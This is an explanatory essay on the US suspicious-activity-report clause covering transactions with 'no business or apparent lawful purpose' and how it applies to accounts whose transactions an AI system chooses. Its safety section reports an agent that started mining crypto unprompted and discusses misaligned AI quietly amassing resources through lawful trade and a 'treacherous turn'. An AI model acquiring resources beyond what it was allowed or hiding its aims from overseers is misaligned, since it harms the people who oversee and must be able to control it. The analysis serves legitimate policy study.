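# The "no business or apparent lawful purpose" clause in US suspicious-activity rules and accounts run by AI

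## Suspicious-activity reports and accounts run by AI

Banks in the United States must report suspicious transactions to the federal government. Most of the rule concerns money from crime, or customers who try to dodge the reporting system. One clause is wider and does not require the bank to identify a crime. It covers a transaction with "no business or apparent lawful purpose", or one that doesn't fit the customer, when the bank has examined the facts and knows of no reasonable explanation.

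AI systems that can earn and spend money raise a problem for this clause. Suppose an AI system writes software for clients, lawfully and without deceiving anyone, and its earnings build up every month in an account in someone else's name. The account holder pays the tax, but nobody, including the holder, can say what the money is for. It is unclear whether the bank must report the account to the government.

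### How the reporting system works

The duty to report suspicious transactions comes from the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), which Congress first passed in 1970. The BSA imposes requirements against money laundering and terrorist financing on financial institutions (FDIC, 2026). The institutions keep records of what their customers do with money and send some of that information to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that writes the BSA rules. A report about a suspicious transaction is called a suspicious activity report (SAR).

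FinCEN set up the present system in a 1996 rule that created a single form, filing point and database for these reports. The rule's definition of "bank" includes thrifts and credit unions. Brokers, casinos and money transmitters, among others, have parallel duties. Investment advisers do not yet, because FinCEN has postponed their SAR rule until January 1, 2028. Until then, when an AI manages a portfolio through an adviser, only the bank or broker that holds the assets has a duty to report suspicious activity.

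Bank examiners work from a common manual, which bank supervisors publish through a council called the FFIEC. Its chapter on SARs, *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, lists what a bank must report. The bank must report crimes by its own insiders in any amount, and other crimes from $5,000 if it can identify a suspect or from $25,000 if it can't. It must also report transactions of $5,000 or more that are suspicious under FinCEN's rule. Only this last duty might apply to an account where nobody has committed a crime.

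FinCEN's rule for banks is 31 CFR 1020.320. The text in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the government's online edition, was current to August 2026. The $5,000 can be a single transaction or a total, so a run of small payments may add up to a reportable one. The bank must file if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the transaction falls into one of three categories:

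- The transaction involves money from illegal activity, or someone is using it to hide such money.
- Someone has designed the transaction to evade the BSA's own requirements, for instance by splitting a large cash deposit into small ones.
- The transaction has no business or apparent lawful purpose, or is not the sort this customer would normally make, and the bank "knows of no reasonable explanation" for it.

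The last of these is the clause. It has a purpose limb (no business or apparent lawful purpose) and a customer limb (not what this particular customer would be expected to do). Either limb is enough if the explanation test is also met, meaning the bank has looked at the available facts and still knows of no reasonable explanation. "Reason to suspect" is the lowest of the three mental states. A bank meets it when the facts it knew should have raised suspicion, even if nobody there was suspicious.

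These rules apply to transactions, and a large balance is not a transaction. The manual's list of transactions includes deposits, withdrawals, transfers, loans, purchases of securities and "any other payment, transfer, or delivery by, through, or to a bank". But money accumulates in an account through deposits, so a bank with doubts about a growing balance could tie those doubts to the deposits.

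The bank must file within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may be grounds for a SAR. If it has no suspect by then, it may take another 30 days to look for one, but it must file within 60 days of detection. For urgent matters, such as an ongoing laundering scheme, it must also telephone law enforcement immediately. It must keep a copy of the SAR and the supporting documents for five years.

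A bank and its staff may not disclose a SAR, or anything that would reveal that one exists, so the customer is not told. If a court subpoenas a SAR, they must refuse to produce it and notify FinCEN. FinCEN can read the reports, and so can federal, state and local law enforcement and the agencies that examine banks for compliance with the BSA. Officials may disclose a SAR only as their official duties require, which rules out giving it to a private litigant. AI developers are not permitted readers, and neither are government institutes that study AI but do not enforce the law or examine banks. If a bank did file a SAR on an AI's earnings, the people best able to interpret it would not normally see it.

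According to the FFIEC manual, federal law also bars customers from suing a bank over a SAR, even a voluntary one below the reporting threshold. A bank that fails to file a required SAR may violate the BSA. A bank in doubt therefore has good reason to file.

Regulators were revising much of the surrounding law in 2026. FinCEN and the bank supervisors proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programs, which would push banks to focus on the highest risks. *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, still described these rules as proposals in late October. They would not change the SAR threshold, though FinCEN's director told lawmakers in July that the Treasury might raise it, as Roland reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026).

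### Accounts that an AI runs

An AI-run account is held in a person's or company's name, but an AI system chooses its transactions without anyone approving each one. A standing order doesn't make an account AI-run, because a person fixed the payment in advance. An assistant that drafts payments for its user to approve doesn't either.

Unexplained autonomous accumulation is lawful income that builds up in an AI-run account for no purpose that the named holder can state. The holder may know how the money comes in, but does not know what the AI is keeping it for, if anything. A retired teacher who uses a trading agent to grow her savings can state a purpose, so her account is outside the definition no matter how large it gets or how little she understands the trades.

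An account run by AI can take several forms, which differ in who would have to report. In the simplest, a person opens an account, passes the identity check, and then gives an agent access. Commercial products already let agents make purchases through their users' bank accounts and payment networks, as Marino and Juels note in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025). The consultancy KPMG thinks BSA expectations, including those for SARs, remain the same when agents do this. That view is not binding, but the text of the rule supports it. The rule covers any transaction "conducted or attempted by, at, or through the bank", and makes no exception for transactions chosen by software.

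An AI might instead run a company's business, in which case the bank's customer is the company. The AI may set the prices, sign up the clients and pay the suppliers, but the company still has people behind it on paper. Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026). A bank that wants to know who those people are must find out for itself. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted US businesses from disclosing their true owners to the government, which eliminated a database that banks had hoped would help with their own checks, according to *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026). The rules for those checks may also change. The FDIC announced on November 17 that FinCEN had proposed a revision, with 60 days for comment after publication.

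Most US crypto exchanges come under a different rule because they are money services businesses (MSBs), the BSA category that covers money transmitters. The MSB rule, in eCFR's *Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions*, has a lower general threshold of $2,000 and expressly covers patterns of transactions as well as single ones. It contains the purpose limb and the explanation test but no customer limb. If a quiet account suddenly starts earning thousands of dollars a day, the change alone doesn't require the exchange to file a report. The activity must also fall under the purpose limb or one of the categories that involve crime or evasion.

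Finally, an AI can control a crypto wallet that no institution holds. Whoever has the private key, a long secret number, can move the money, and an AI system can have the key. Only institutions have a duty to file SARs, so nobody is in a position to file one on such a wallet. Central to Marino and Juels's argument is the contrast with ordinary money, which generally has to sit at a bank or something like it, where governments can watch or stop it. Governments can reach self-held crypto mainly at the exchanges and other places where people turn it into ordinary money or goods. Marino and Juels describe ways around those too, such as using exchanges that barely check their customers. FinCEN proposed rules on self-held wallets in 2020 and formally dropped them in October 2026, as Pape reported in *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware* (2026).

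An AI system is never the customer at a bank or an exchange, because US law does not treat it as a person who can hold rights or owe duties. The account has to be in the name of a human or a legal entity such as a company. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security problems in commerce by AI agents, treats the matter as less settled. It notes that the rules on identifying customers assume human account holders, and questions who the "customer" is when an agent controls the account and transacts independently. It warns that launderers could exploit this ambiguity by passing money through chains of agents to hide the real owner.

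Formally, the customer is whoever is named on the account. Identity checks rest on the assumption that this person can also explain what the money is for. When an AI runs the account, a fully identified, honest and cooperative customer may be unable to give a useful explanation when the bank asks.

Arbel and colleagues propose strengthening the link between the AI and the name through a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. Each of its acts would carry a digital certificate that traces back to the owners, much as know-your-customer rules tie payments to identifiable people. No legislature has adopted the proposal. A bank could learn from the certificates whose AI was earning the money, but it would need other information to learn why.

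### Why lawful earning is a safety concern

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. Researchers who worry about such systems have long expected them to seek money whatever their final goals, because buying computing power and paying people to do things would help with nearly any goal. Marino and Juels argue that the ability to acquire crypto is practically the same as the ability to acquire resources, which safety evaluators commonly class as a dangerous capability.

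The incidents that get attention involve an AI taking something it was not allowed to take. An agent being trained by a team affiliated with Alibaba tried to mine cryptocurrency without being told to, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists "unauthorized resource acquisition" among seven warning signs that people are losing control of an AI system, and defines it as an effort to obtain resources "beyond authorized boundaries". An agent that makes money on its owner's instructions is within those boundaries, so under this definition its earnings are not a warning sign, whatever it intends to do with them.

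*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) uses a simple game to argue that a capable misaligned AI would prefer to stay within the law. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) wants zinc, and can buy it or steal it. Stealing saves the purchase price, so the AI is better off stealing if nobody responds. People can respond with a sanction that would leave the AI worse off than if it had bought the zinc. Imposing the sanction would cause them a loss, C, while letting the theft go would cause them a loss, H. They will punish a theft only if C is smaller than H. The AI can foresee this, so it buys when C is smaller and steals when C is larger. The paper concludes that where sanctions are credible, trade is the AI's best way to get resources and "even a misaligned ASI will follow the law".

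The paper offers this as a reason for some optimism, since people in the model are better off when the AI trades. The result is less reassuring for a reporting system that looks mainly for crime, because an AI with bad goals and good judgment would build up its resources through ordinary-looking sales and purchases, and a bank would see no theft or fraud to report. The conclusion also depends on C staying below H. If an AI's wealth made it harder to punish, C could come to exceed H, but only after the AI had finished accumulating that wealth.

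People may also not understand an AI's lawful methods. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a thought experiment in which someone gives an AI the world's financial information and all its laws, with the goal of "maximum profit legally". The AI is expected to find new legal tricks, some so far beyond human understanding that people never notice them. A bank that noticed the income might be unable to explain it, and the lack of an explanation matters under the clause in a way that it doesn't under the rest of the SAR rule.

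This may not be much of a problem, since skilled people often get rich by lawful trade, and that is mostly good for those they trade with. Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that their A-corps would hasten a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it has the means not to. They reply that a misaligned AI would seek resources anyway, by less visible routes, and that a lawful route keeps the assets where courts can confiscate them and gives the AI more to lose by going rogue. They also concede that a human owner who did not share the AI's goals might take the money out as dividends and wind the company up. Accumulation is therefore a worry only if the owner is inattentive or content to let the balance grow.

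The reply is good, but it depends on someone watching the lawful route. Money in accounts is watched mostly by banks and exchanges, which report what they see mainly through SARs. An AI that earns its money honestly and moves it openly gives them no criminal proceeds or evasion of the BSA to report, so if they have to report it at all, it will be under the "no business or apparent lawful purpose" clause.

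## What the clause requires, step by step

A bank has to file a report under the clause only if the answer to each of five questions is yes. The rule runs them together in one long sentence, but they are easier to follow apart:

1. Did someone conduct or attempt a transaction by, at or through the bank?
2. Did it involve at least $5,000, alone or added together with others?
3. Does the bank know or suspect that the transaction fits step 4, or have reason to suspect it?
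4. Does the transaction lack a business or apparent lawful purpose (the purpose limb), or is it not the sort that this customer would normally make (the customer limb)?
5. After examining the available facts, does the bank still know of no reasonable explanation (the explanation test)?

Suppose a school bus driver's account receives little except her wages. Over three weeks, six strangers send her $4,000 each. The transfers go through the bank, and although each is under $5,000, they total $24,000. Nobody would expect this of her, and a careful bank would notice, so the first four answers are yes. The bank phones her, and she explains that she has been selling her late father's coin collection and sends the auction listings. The bank now knows of a reasonable explanation and doesn't have to file.

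If she had refused to explain the money and the bank had found no other explanation, the bank would have had to file a report. If just one stranger had paid her, the case would have ended at step 2, however odd the payment looked. The bank could still have reported the payment voluntarily if it believed the payment was relevant to a possible violation of law.

The five steps don't mention a violation of law. Lawyers can still argue about whether the bank must at least suspect one, because the general duty at the top of the rule covers suspicious transactions "relevant to a possible violation of law or regulation".

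### Transactions and the $5,000 threshold

The rules define "transaction" broadly. When FinCEN proposed a similar rule for securities brokers in 2001, it said the definition generally follows the one Congress adopted in 1986 when it made money laundering a crime. A transaction need not involve cash. Attempts also count, so a bank may have to report a transfer it refused to carry out.

The SAR rule sets no time limit for reaching the $5,000 threshold, so payments of $500 a month would reach it in the tenth month. By contrast, the separate rule on large cash transactions requires banks to add up a customer's cash over a single business day and report totals above $10,000. The SAR rule doesn't specify which payments a bank should add together. Presumably they must have something in common, since otherwise almost every account would eventually reach the threshold.

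Banks do not have to inspect every transaction above the threshold. In its 2002 final rule for brokers, FinCEN wrote that it expects every type of institution with a SAR duty to assess its own risks, design monitoring to suit them, and report all the suspicious transactions it detects. The FFIEC likewise accepts in its examiners' manual that a bank can't detect every illicit transaction that passes through it. In practice, a person or a computer has to flag an account before anybody takes it through the remaining steps.

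### Reason to suspect

The lowest mental state in step 3, "reason to suspect," is objective. FinCEN explained in 2002 that an institution has reason to suspect a transaction if a reasonable institution in similar circumstances, on the facts existing at the time, would have suspected that it was reportable. One commenter wanted FinCEN to delete the phrase and deal with careless firms by judging their anti-money-laundering programs as a whole. FinCEN kept it because it thought it could not enforce the rule adequately without an objective standard, and courts later applied that standard to the broker Alpine Securities. FinCEN also called the standard flexible. Because it refers to "similar circumstances," a large firm with elaborate monitoring could have reason to suspect something that a small one would miss.

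In the rule, the words "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect that" introduce everything that follows, including the explanation test. Read literally, the rule would require a bank to suspect that it knows of no explanation, which makes little sense because a bank does not normally need to suspect what it knows. The sensible reading is that these words apply only to the two limbs, and that the explanation test depends on what the bank knows after looking into the transaction.

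Even on that reading, the standard is unusual. To report criminal proceeds, a bank has to suspect a crime, but to report under the purpose limb, it has to suspect that a transaction has no purpose. The main evidence for that is that somebody looked for a purpose and didn't find one. So a bank's ignorance, which would normally be a reason not to accuse anyone, counts in favor of filing.

### "No business or apparent lawful purpose"

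In ordinary English, "no A or B" means neither. A house with no gas or electricity, for example, lacks both. So a transaction almost certainly falls under the purpose limb only if it has neither a business purpose nor an apparent lawful one. The phrase could conceivably cover a transaction that lacks just one of them, but then every large wedding gift would fall under the limb, because a gift has no business purpose. The explanation test in step 5 would exclude nearly all of those gifts, so the result would be clumsy rather than disastrous. Still, it is hard to believe that anyone meant to include all private transactions and then rely on step 5 to exclude them.

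A smaller problem is which words "apparent" qualifies, though the answer hardly matters to a bank deciding whether to file. The word comes after "business or", so it most naturally qualifies only "lawful purpose". A lawful purpose must then be visible, whereas a business purpose need only exist. Suppose a company pays $40,000 under a genuine but secret contract. The payment has a business purpose, so strictly it falls outside the limb, even though the bank can't see that purpose. But if the payment looks pointless enough, the bank has reason to suspect that it has no business purpose, and step 3 requires only that suspicion.

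The more important question is whether the clause covers a transaction that looks neither lawful nor unlawful because its purpose is unknown. It does if the clause covers any transaction with no visible lawful purpose, but not if it covers only transactions that look unlawful. FinCEN supported both readings in the same 2002 document. It described reportable transactions as including those that "do not seem to be designed to make economic sense", but also wrote that "no business or apparent lawful purpose" should cover transactions "that appear unlawful for virtually any reason".

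Those descriptions refer to different things. A bribe makes economic sense to the person who pays it. Moving the same $10,000 back and forth between two accounts every morning makes no economic sense, but it may be legal.

The context helps to reconcile FinCEN's passage about unlawful transactions with its remark about economic sense. FinCEN wrote the passage while defending a proposed category for brokers that covered suspected crimes. It wanted to be sure of catching lawfully earned money on its way to a criminal use, such as funding terrorism, and it argued that the older wording already reached such cases. FinCEN was therefore arguing that the purpose limb includes transactions that appear unlawful, which doesn't mean that it includes only those. The remark about economic sense suggests that FinCEN thought the limb covered other transactions too.

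The rule refers to the purpose of the *transaction*, but it leaves unclear whether that includes what the money is ultimately for. This ambiguity gets less attention than the others, but it may be the most important one for money that an AI earns. When a client pays a programmer's invoice, the payment settles the invoice, which is a business purpose whatever the programmer does with the money. A bank could call the payment purposeless only by considering what the money is ultimately for, which the wording neither rules out nor clearly calls for.

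### What counts as an explanation

The explanation test applies to both limbs. The comma before "and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation" supports this reading, and so does the MSB rule in eCFR, which has no customer limb and so can only apply the test to the purpose limb. In theory, one could read the sentence as applying the test only to the customer limb, in which case a transaction without a purpose would be reportable whatever the bank found out afterwards.

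Steps 4 and 5 overlap, since a bank that can see a lawful purpose already has an explanation. They differ mainly in timing. Step 4 is about how a transaction looks when someone first notices it, and step 5 is about what the bank knows after looking into it. The bus driver's transfers, for example, looked odd at step 4 but ordinary by the end of step 5.

The rule does not specify how much the bank must investigate. "The available facts" could mean only what is already in the bank's files (the account's history and whatever the customer said when opening it), or it could include what the bank might easily learn from a phone call or a public register. The rule does not expressly require the bank to ask the customer. But "after examining" implies some effort, and FinCEN described the whole reporting standard as reflecting "a concept of due diligence". A bank that skipped an obvious phone call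 would therefore have a weak claim to have examined the available facts.

Such a bank would probably file too many reports. A bank that asks fewer questions knows of fewer explanations, so it files more often. The 30-day deadline also encourages filing, since a bank can't wait indefinitely for a customer to reply.

The rule allows a fairly wide range of explanations. The facts the bank examines include the "background and possible purpose of the transaction", and the word "possible" lets the bank work out an innocent purpose for itself. The explanation has to be reasonable, but the customer doesn't have to supply it and the bank doesn't have to prove it.

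The explanation also has to be "for the transaction", which in ordinary cases means an account of where the money came from and why it moved. The bus driver told the bank about the coins but not what she planned to do with the $24,000, and the bank had no need to ask. If a good account of the source is always enough, a customer who can document honest earnings will nearly always pass, even without knowing what the money is for. But the rule mentions purpose as well as background, so a bank that wanted to insist on knowing the purpose would have some text to rely on.

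### Growing balances

The deposits behind a growing balance may each look innocent. The question is then whether the bank can treat them as a pattern.

The rules for brokers and MSBs cover a transaction "or a pattern of transactions of which the transaction is a part". The bank rule in eCFR lacks those words. In 2002, some commenters on the brokers' rule argued that it was unfair to make brokers report patterns when banks did not have to. FinCEN replied that the wording only made explicit a requirement that it believed was already implicit in the bank rules. An institution must report a series of transactions that forms a suspicious pattern, even if no single transaction would raise suspicion.

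This was the agency's opinion about one rule, given in the preamble to another. A bank could argue that FinCEN has had more than twenty years to add the missing words, but that argument would probably fail because the bank rule already covers transactions that "aggregate" $5,000, which assumes that someone is looking at several of them together. It would be strange to let a bank add up transactions for the threshold but forbid it to consider them together for any other purpose.

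A bank can therefore report a run of deposits, but it must do so only if the run meets one of the rule's limbs. Looking at the deposits as a pattern is of limited help in deciding this. Patterns usually matter because they reveal something that the individual transactions conceal, such as a large cash deposit split into small ones. Twenty-four monthly payments for software, taken together, look like two years of income from software. A balance that only grows is odd because nothing leaves the account, but the absence of withdrawals is not a transaction.

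The customer limb gives the bank more to examine, because the bank can ask whether this customer would be expected to receive deposits of this size at all. The FFIEC manual lists reports of significant balance changes among the tools banks use to find unusual activity, so a bank can properly start an inquiry because of a balance, even though the resulting SAR would have to be about the deposits. The manual also warns against judging an account purely by its own history, because activity can be regular and still unlike that of similar accounts. Its example is a check-cashing business that deposits large sums of currency, when such a business would normally withdraw currency to pay its customers. By the same logic, an AI's earnings wouldn't become normal for a customer merely because they had been arriving for years.

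### Hidden control of lawful money

The category on criminal proceeds covers transactions meant to hide the "ownership, nature, source, location, or control" of money. An AI that secretly ran an account in someone else's name would be hiding control of it, so this category might seem to make the clause unnecessary for such accounts.

Hiding who controls funds is not enough if the funds are lawful, because the list ends with "of such funds or assets", which refers to funds "derived from illegal activities". The rules for brokers and MSBs have the same limitation. A bank that discovered an AI secretly controlled an account, but had no reason to think the money came from illegal activity, would not have to report it under these words alone.

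Other parts of the rule might still apply. If someone designed the transactions to get around the BSA's requirements, the category on evasion would cover them. If the holder lied to the bank about who was running the account, the lie might be an offense in itself, depending on the facts. Otherwise the hidden control matters only because it leaves the bank with activity it can't explain, which is what the clause addresses.

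### How the rule differs between institutions

FinCEN wrote separate SAR rules for different kinds of institution. In the Code of Federal Regulations, the rule for securities brokers is *Reports by brokers or dealers in securities of suspicious transactions*, and the rule for mutual funds is *Reports by mutual funds of suspicious transactions*. The table compares these with the rules for banks and MSBs, and with one FinCEN proposed in April 2026 for stablecoin issuers.

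| Institution | Threshold | Mentions patterns | Purpose limb | Customer limb | Separate category for facilitating crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | $5,000 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Broker-dealers | $5,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mutual funds | $5,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MSBs | $2,000 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stablecoin issuers (proposed) | $5,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

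The last column matters less than it appears to. FinCEN has included a category on facilitating crime in every SAR rule it has issued since 2001, but the bank rule is older and lacks one. FinCEN wrote in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a proposal it issued with OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, that it doesn't believe this category adds substantially to the other three. Under FinCEN's own bank rule, banks have to rely on the purpose limb to catch legally obtained money headed for a criminal use.

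The MSB row matters more, because most US crypto exchanges are MSBs. Their lower threshold of $2,000 dates from a rule of March 2000. According to a summary by FinCEN and OFAC, FinCEN chose that figure partly because law enforcement had reported serious abuse of money transmission in even smaller amounts. FinCEN also wanted to cover transfers below $3,000, the level at which MSBs had to start keeping records of them. The other reasons were the relationship between transmitters and their agents, and the state of regulation at the time, when federal rules for MSBs were new and state rules were uneven. The threshold stays at $5,000 when an issuer of money orders or traveler's checks finds the suspicious activity by reviewing records of instruments it has already sold or processed.

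The MSB rule probably has no customer limb because the typical MSB of 2000 was a counter where people sent money abroad or bought money orders, often without opening an account. A clerk who may never have seen the customer before can't judge what would be normal for that person. That reason applies poorly to a modern crypto exchange, which typically holds accounts for years and has a full record of what each customer does.

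The omission changes the result in cases like the bus driver's. Suppose the six strangers had each sent her $4,000 in crypto through an exchange. Every transfer would exceed the $2,000 threshold by itself, but being out of character for her wouldn't be enough to require a report. The exchange would have to suspect that the transfers served no business or apparent lawful purpose, and payments from strangers often have an obvious one, which is to pay for something she sold them. Her history would still be relevant as evidence of purpose.

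### The proposal for stablecoin issuers

A stablecoin is a crypto token meant to keep a steady value, nearly always one US dollar. Stablecoins are convenient for software to earn and hold, so their issuers' duties could matter a good deal for AI-run accounts. The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in 2025, requires the government to treat permitted issuers as financial institutions under the BSA. The April proposal would implement this requirement.

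Issuers regulated as MSBs currently have a $2,000 threshold and no customer limb. The proposal would raise their threshold to $5,000 and add the customer limb. FinCEN and OFAC justify the higher threshold by saying that FinCEN's rules use $5,000 for the types of institution that must run formal customer identification programs, as the GENIUS Act requires of issuers. They also say that issuers, unlike money transmitters, have no network of agents and rarely deal with their own customers in amounts below $5,000. The proposal's explanatory section describes the clause without the customer limb, but the proposed regulation, which is what would bind issuers, includes it.

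However, the customer limb would apply to very few people. An issuer's direct customers, who buy new tokens from it or redeem old ones, are mostly a few large institutions. Everyone else gets tokens from other holders, in what the proposal calls the secondary market. The issuer can see these transfers because they run through its smart contract, a blockchain program that moves tokens automatically. But under the proposal, using this program would not by itself make a transfer between third parties a transaction "by, at, or through" the issuer.

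FinCEN made this choice while acknowledging that most illicit finance involving stablecoins happens on the secondary market. It reasoned that issuers would otherwise have to monitor transfers worldwide, often without knowing who was behind them or why. It expected many of the resulting reports to contain little information, and worried that issuers would file large numbers of defensive SARs to avoid criticism from examiners. It also considered and provisionally rejected narrower duties, such as requiring a report whenever an issuer happened to learn that a secondary transfer was suspicious. Issuers could still report such transfers voluntarily, with the usual legal protection. They would also need the technical means to freeze tokens held by others when a court or agency lawfully ordered it.

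The clause works differently for an issuer than for a bank. An issuer that watches tokens move between two anonymous wallets will very often know of no reasonable explanation. Applied literally, the explanation test would make the issuer report a large share of such transfers, at least where it also had reason to suspect that they lacked a purpose. FinCEN treated the issuer's lack of information as a reason to excuse it from reporting. It added that the new wording does not reflect a view on the SAR rules for other institutions, so a bank could not cite the wording as authority. But the wording suggests that FinCEN sees little value in reports whose main content is that the institution doesn't know what is going on.

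If clients paid an AI in stablecoins and it kept them in its own wallet, every payment would be a secondary transfer and so fall under the exclusion. The issuer would have no duty to report any of these payments, even though its program would process them all.

The comment period on the proposal closed on June 9, 2026, and the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) still listed it among proposed rules in late July. On October 21, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its own final rule on stablecoins. According to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026), that rule takes effect with the GENIUS Act on January 18, 2027, and leaves BSA matters to a separate rulemaking in coordination with the Treasury. FinCEN does not appear to have finalized its SAR rule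 for issuers by early December, so issuers regulated as MSBs remain under the MSB version.

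## Whether the clause requires a suspected violation of law

It is unclear whether a bank must suspect a violation of law before the clause requires it to file a SAR. FinCEN's power to require SARs comes from 31 U.S.C. § 5318(g)(1), a provision of the Bank Secrecy Act that Congress added in 1992. It allows the Treasury to make financial institutions report "any suspicious transaction relevant to a possible violation of law or regulation". FinCEN's rule for banks repeats that phrase in its opening paragraph, but the "no business or apparent lawful purpose" clause doesn't mention a violation.

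On the narrow reading, the clause requires a suspected violation of law. An unexplained transaction is evidence, often good evidence, that somebody may have broken the law, but the bank still has to conclude from the facts that a violation is a real possibility. On the broad reading, the lack of an explanation is enough. A transaction that passes the five steps is suspicious, and the bank must report it even if nobody there can think of a law the customer might have broken.

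Usually both readings lead to the same result, because a "possible" violation is easy to suspect. If a customer won't account for $50,000, for example, the bank can easily imagine tax evasion. The readings lead to different results when a bank has good reason to think a transaction is lawful but still can't see its purpose. Suppose a bank looks into the person from the earlier example who moves $10,000 back and forth every morning. It finds that the money came from the sale of her house, that she owns both accounts and that nobody is pressuring her, but she declines to say why she does it. The bank can close its file on the narrow reading but has to report her on the broad one.

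### What banks reported before 1996

FinCEN proposed the clause in September 1995. Its notice in the Federal Register (1995) describes the mix of reporting methods that FinCEN wanted to replace. Banks sent criminal referral forms to their regulators and to the FBI, the Secret Service and the IRS to report known or suspected violations of federal law. They also filed a separate form for large cash transactions, which had a box for marking a transaction as "suspicious". When a transaction seemed suspicious but did not amount to a suspected violation, some banks used the cash form even if no cash had moved, and others telephoned a local office of a federal agency.

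FinCEN combined both kinds of report into one form and explained that the name "Suspicious Activity Report" reflected the merger. This is good evidence for the broad reading. Banks were already reporting transactions that fell short of suspected crimes, and FinCEN commended banks for filing every form that might apply when they were in doubt. If the new duty had covered only suspected violations, the Treasury would have lost some of the reports it was already getting.

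FinCEN also gave a reason why a bank might report a transaction without having a crime in mind. It wrote that bank officials are more likely than government officials to sense which transactions "appear to lack commercial justification". Investigators are better at deciding whether those transactions break a law, and they can compare reports from several banks.

### The international wording

Similar language appeared in international guidance before FinCEN used it in the clause. In April 1990, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G-7 countries set up to coordinate their efforts against money laundering, advised financial institutions in its Recommendation 15 to pay special attention to unusual transactions with "no apparent economic or visible lawful purpose", and to examine their background and purpose as far as possible. The Organization of American States (OAS) issued model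 regulations on laundering drug money in 1992 that, as FinCEN's notice quotes them, called for the same special attention to unusual transactions with "no apparent economic or lawful purpose".

Both texts attach those words to a duty to pay attention, with reporting as a later step. Under the FATF's Recommendation 16, which FinCEN also quoted, countries should permit or require institutions to report when they suspect that funds "stem from a criminal activity". The OAS also put reporting in a separate section, which FinCEN described as linked to the one on special attention. In the FATF's scheme, a transaction's lack of purpose is therefore a reason to examine it, but reporting depends on suspicion of crime.

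FinCEN merged these steps. Under its clause, a bank examines a transaction that has no apparent purpose and reports it if it finds no explanation. The drafting weighs against the narrow reading, because FinCEN quoted one recommendation's formula about suspected criminal funds but wrote its third category in the language of the other. A defender of the narrow reading can fairly object that the borrowed words were only ever a means of finding crime, and that FinCEN claimed to be following the international standards rather than going beyond them. But a country can comply with an international minimum by exceeding it. The European Community had already gone further than the FATF in 1991, when it told member states to have banks report any fact that "might be an indication of money laundering".

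### The 1995 draft and the objection to it

The draft clause was broader than the one that FinCEN adopted. It covered three alternatives:

- The transaction, or its details, appeared to have no business purpose.
- The transaction varied from "the normal methods of financial commerce".
- It was not the sort of transaction to expect from this customer, or from this class of customer.

In the draft, the explanation test applied "in each case". FinCEN dropped those words from the final text but did not suggest that it meant to change the test's scope, so the draft supports applying the test to both limbs of the current clause.

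None of the alternatives refers to illegality, although the draft's category on criminal proceeds required a plan to violate or evade a law or to avoid a reporting requirement. FinCEN was evidently able to include a violation in a category when it wanted to.

Thirty people and organizations, most of them banks or their trade associations, commented in writing on the draft rule. FinCEN's final rule, *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Requirement To Report Suspicious Transactions* (February 1996), records that a number of them opposed reporting transactions "that could not definitively be linked to wrongdoing". Others considered the draft a workable compromise, and one wrote that it matched the training a large bank already gave its staff.

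FinCEN rejected the objection, saying that a reporting rule "can and indeed must" include transactions so far from normal practice that they "legitimately can and should raise suspicions of possible illegality". It reasoned that money laundering consists largely of steps that look lawful, such as opening accounts, wiring funds and investing, but serve an unlawful purpose. It also reasoned that a skilled launderer will often spread these steps across several institutions, so that none of them sees every step.

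Each side can use this reply. FinCEN wrote of "suspicions of possible illegality", which is close to what the narrow reading requires. It also rejected only the demand for a *definitive* link to wrongdoing, and a bank can suspect a violation without such a link. A bank might therefore conclude that it must report strange transactions only if they make it suspect a violation.

But FinCEN's reasons don't fit that conclusion well. If launderers take lawful-looking steps and hide the pattern from each bank, a bank will often see nothing that suggests a violation, and those are the cases FinCEN wanted to catch. The reply reads more naturally as FinCEN's explanation of why it put these transactions in the rule. On that reading, FinCEN had already decided that large, unexplained departures from normal practice point to possible illegality, so banks didn't have to decide it again in each case.

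### The four changes in the final text

FinCEN kept the basic standard but altered the wording in four ways.

In the draft rule, the standard "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" applied to criminal proceeds and evasion, while the third category, which contains the "no business or apparent lawful purpose" clause, depended on how a transaction appeared. The final rule extended the standard to all three categories. FinCEN described the change as making clear that the same standard applies to the "reportable events" in every category. Under the clause, the reportable event is the unusual transaction itself, and FinCEN did not add that the bank must also suspect a violation of law.

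FinCEN deleted the alternative about the normal methods of financial commerce because it thought those words gave banks too little guidance and that "no business purpose" already covered whatever was relevant in them. After the deletion, a bank can't treat a transaction as reportable because the customer does business in an unfamiliar way, unless the unfamiliar method leaves the bank in doubt about the transaction's purpose or is out of character for that customer.

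The words "class of customer" were also removed, leaving only the particular customer, because commenters feared that banks would have to compare groups of people by their personal characteristics. FinCEN expected a separate "know your customer" rule to address how closely banks should monitor transactions. Bank regulators proposed such rules in December 1998 and withdrew them in March 1999, after more than 250,000 people and organizations wrote to oppose them.

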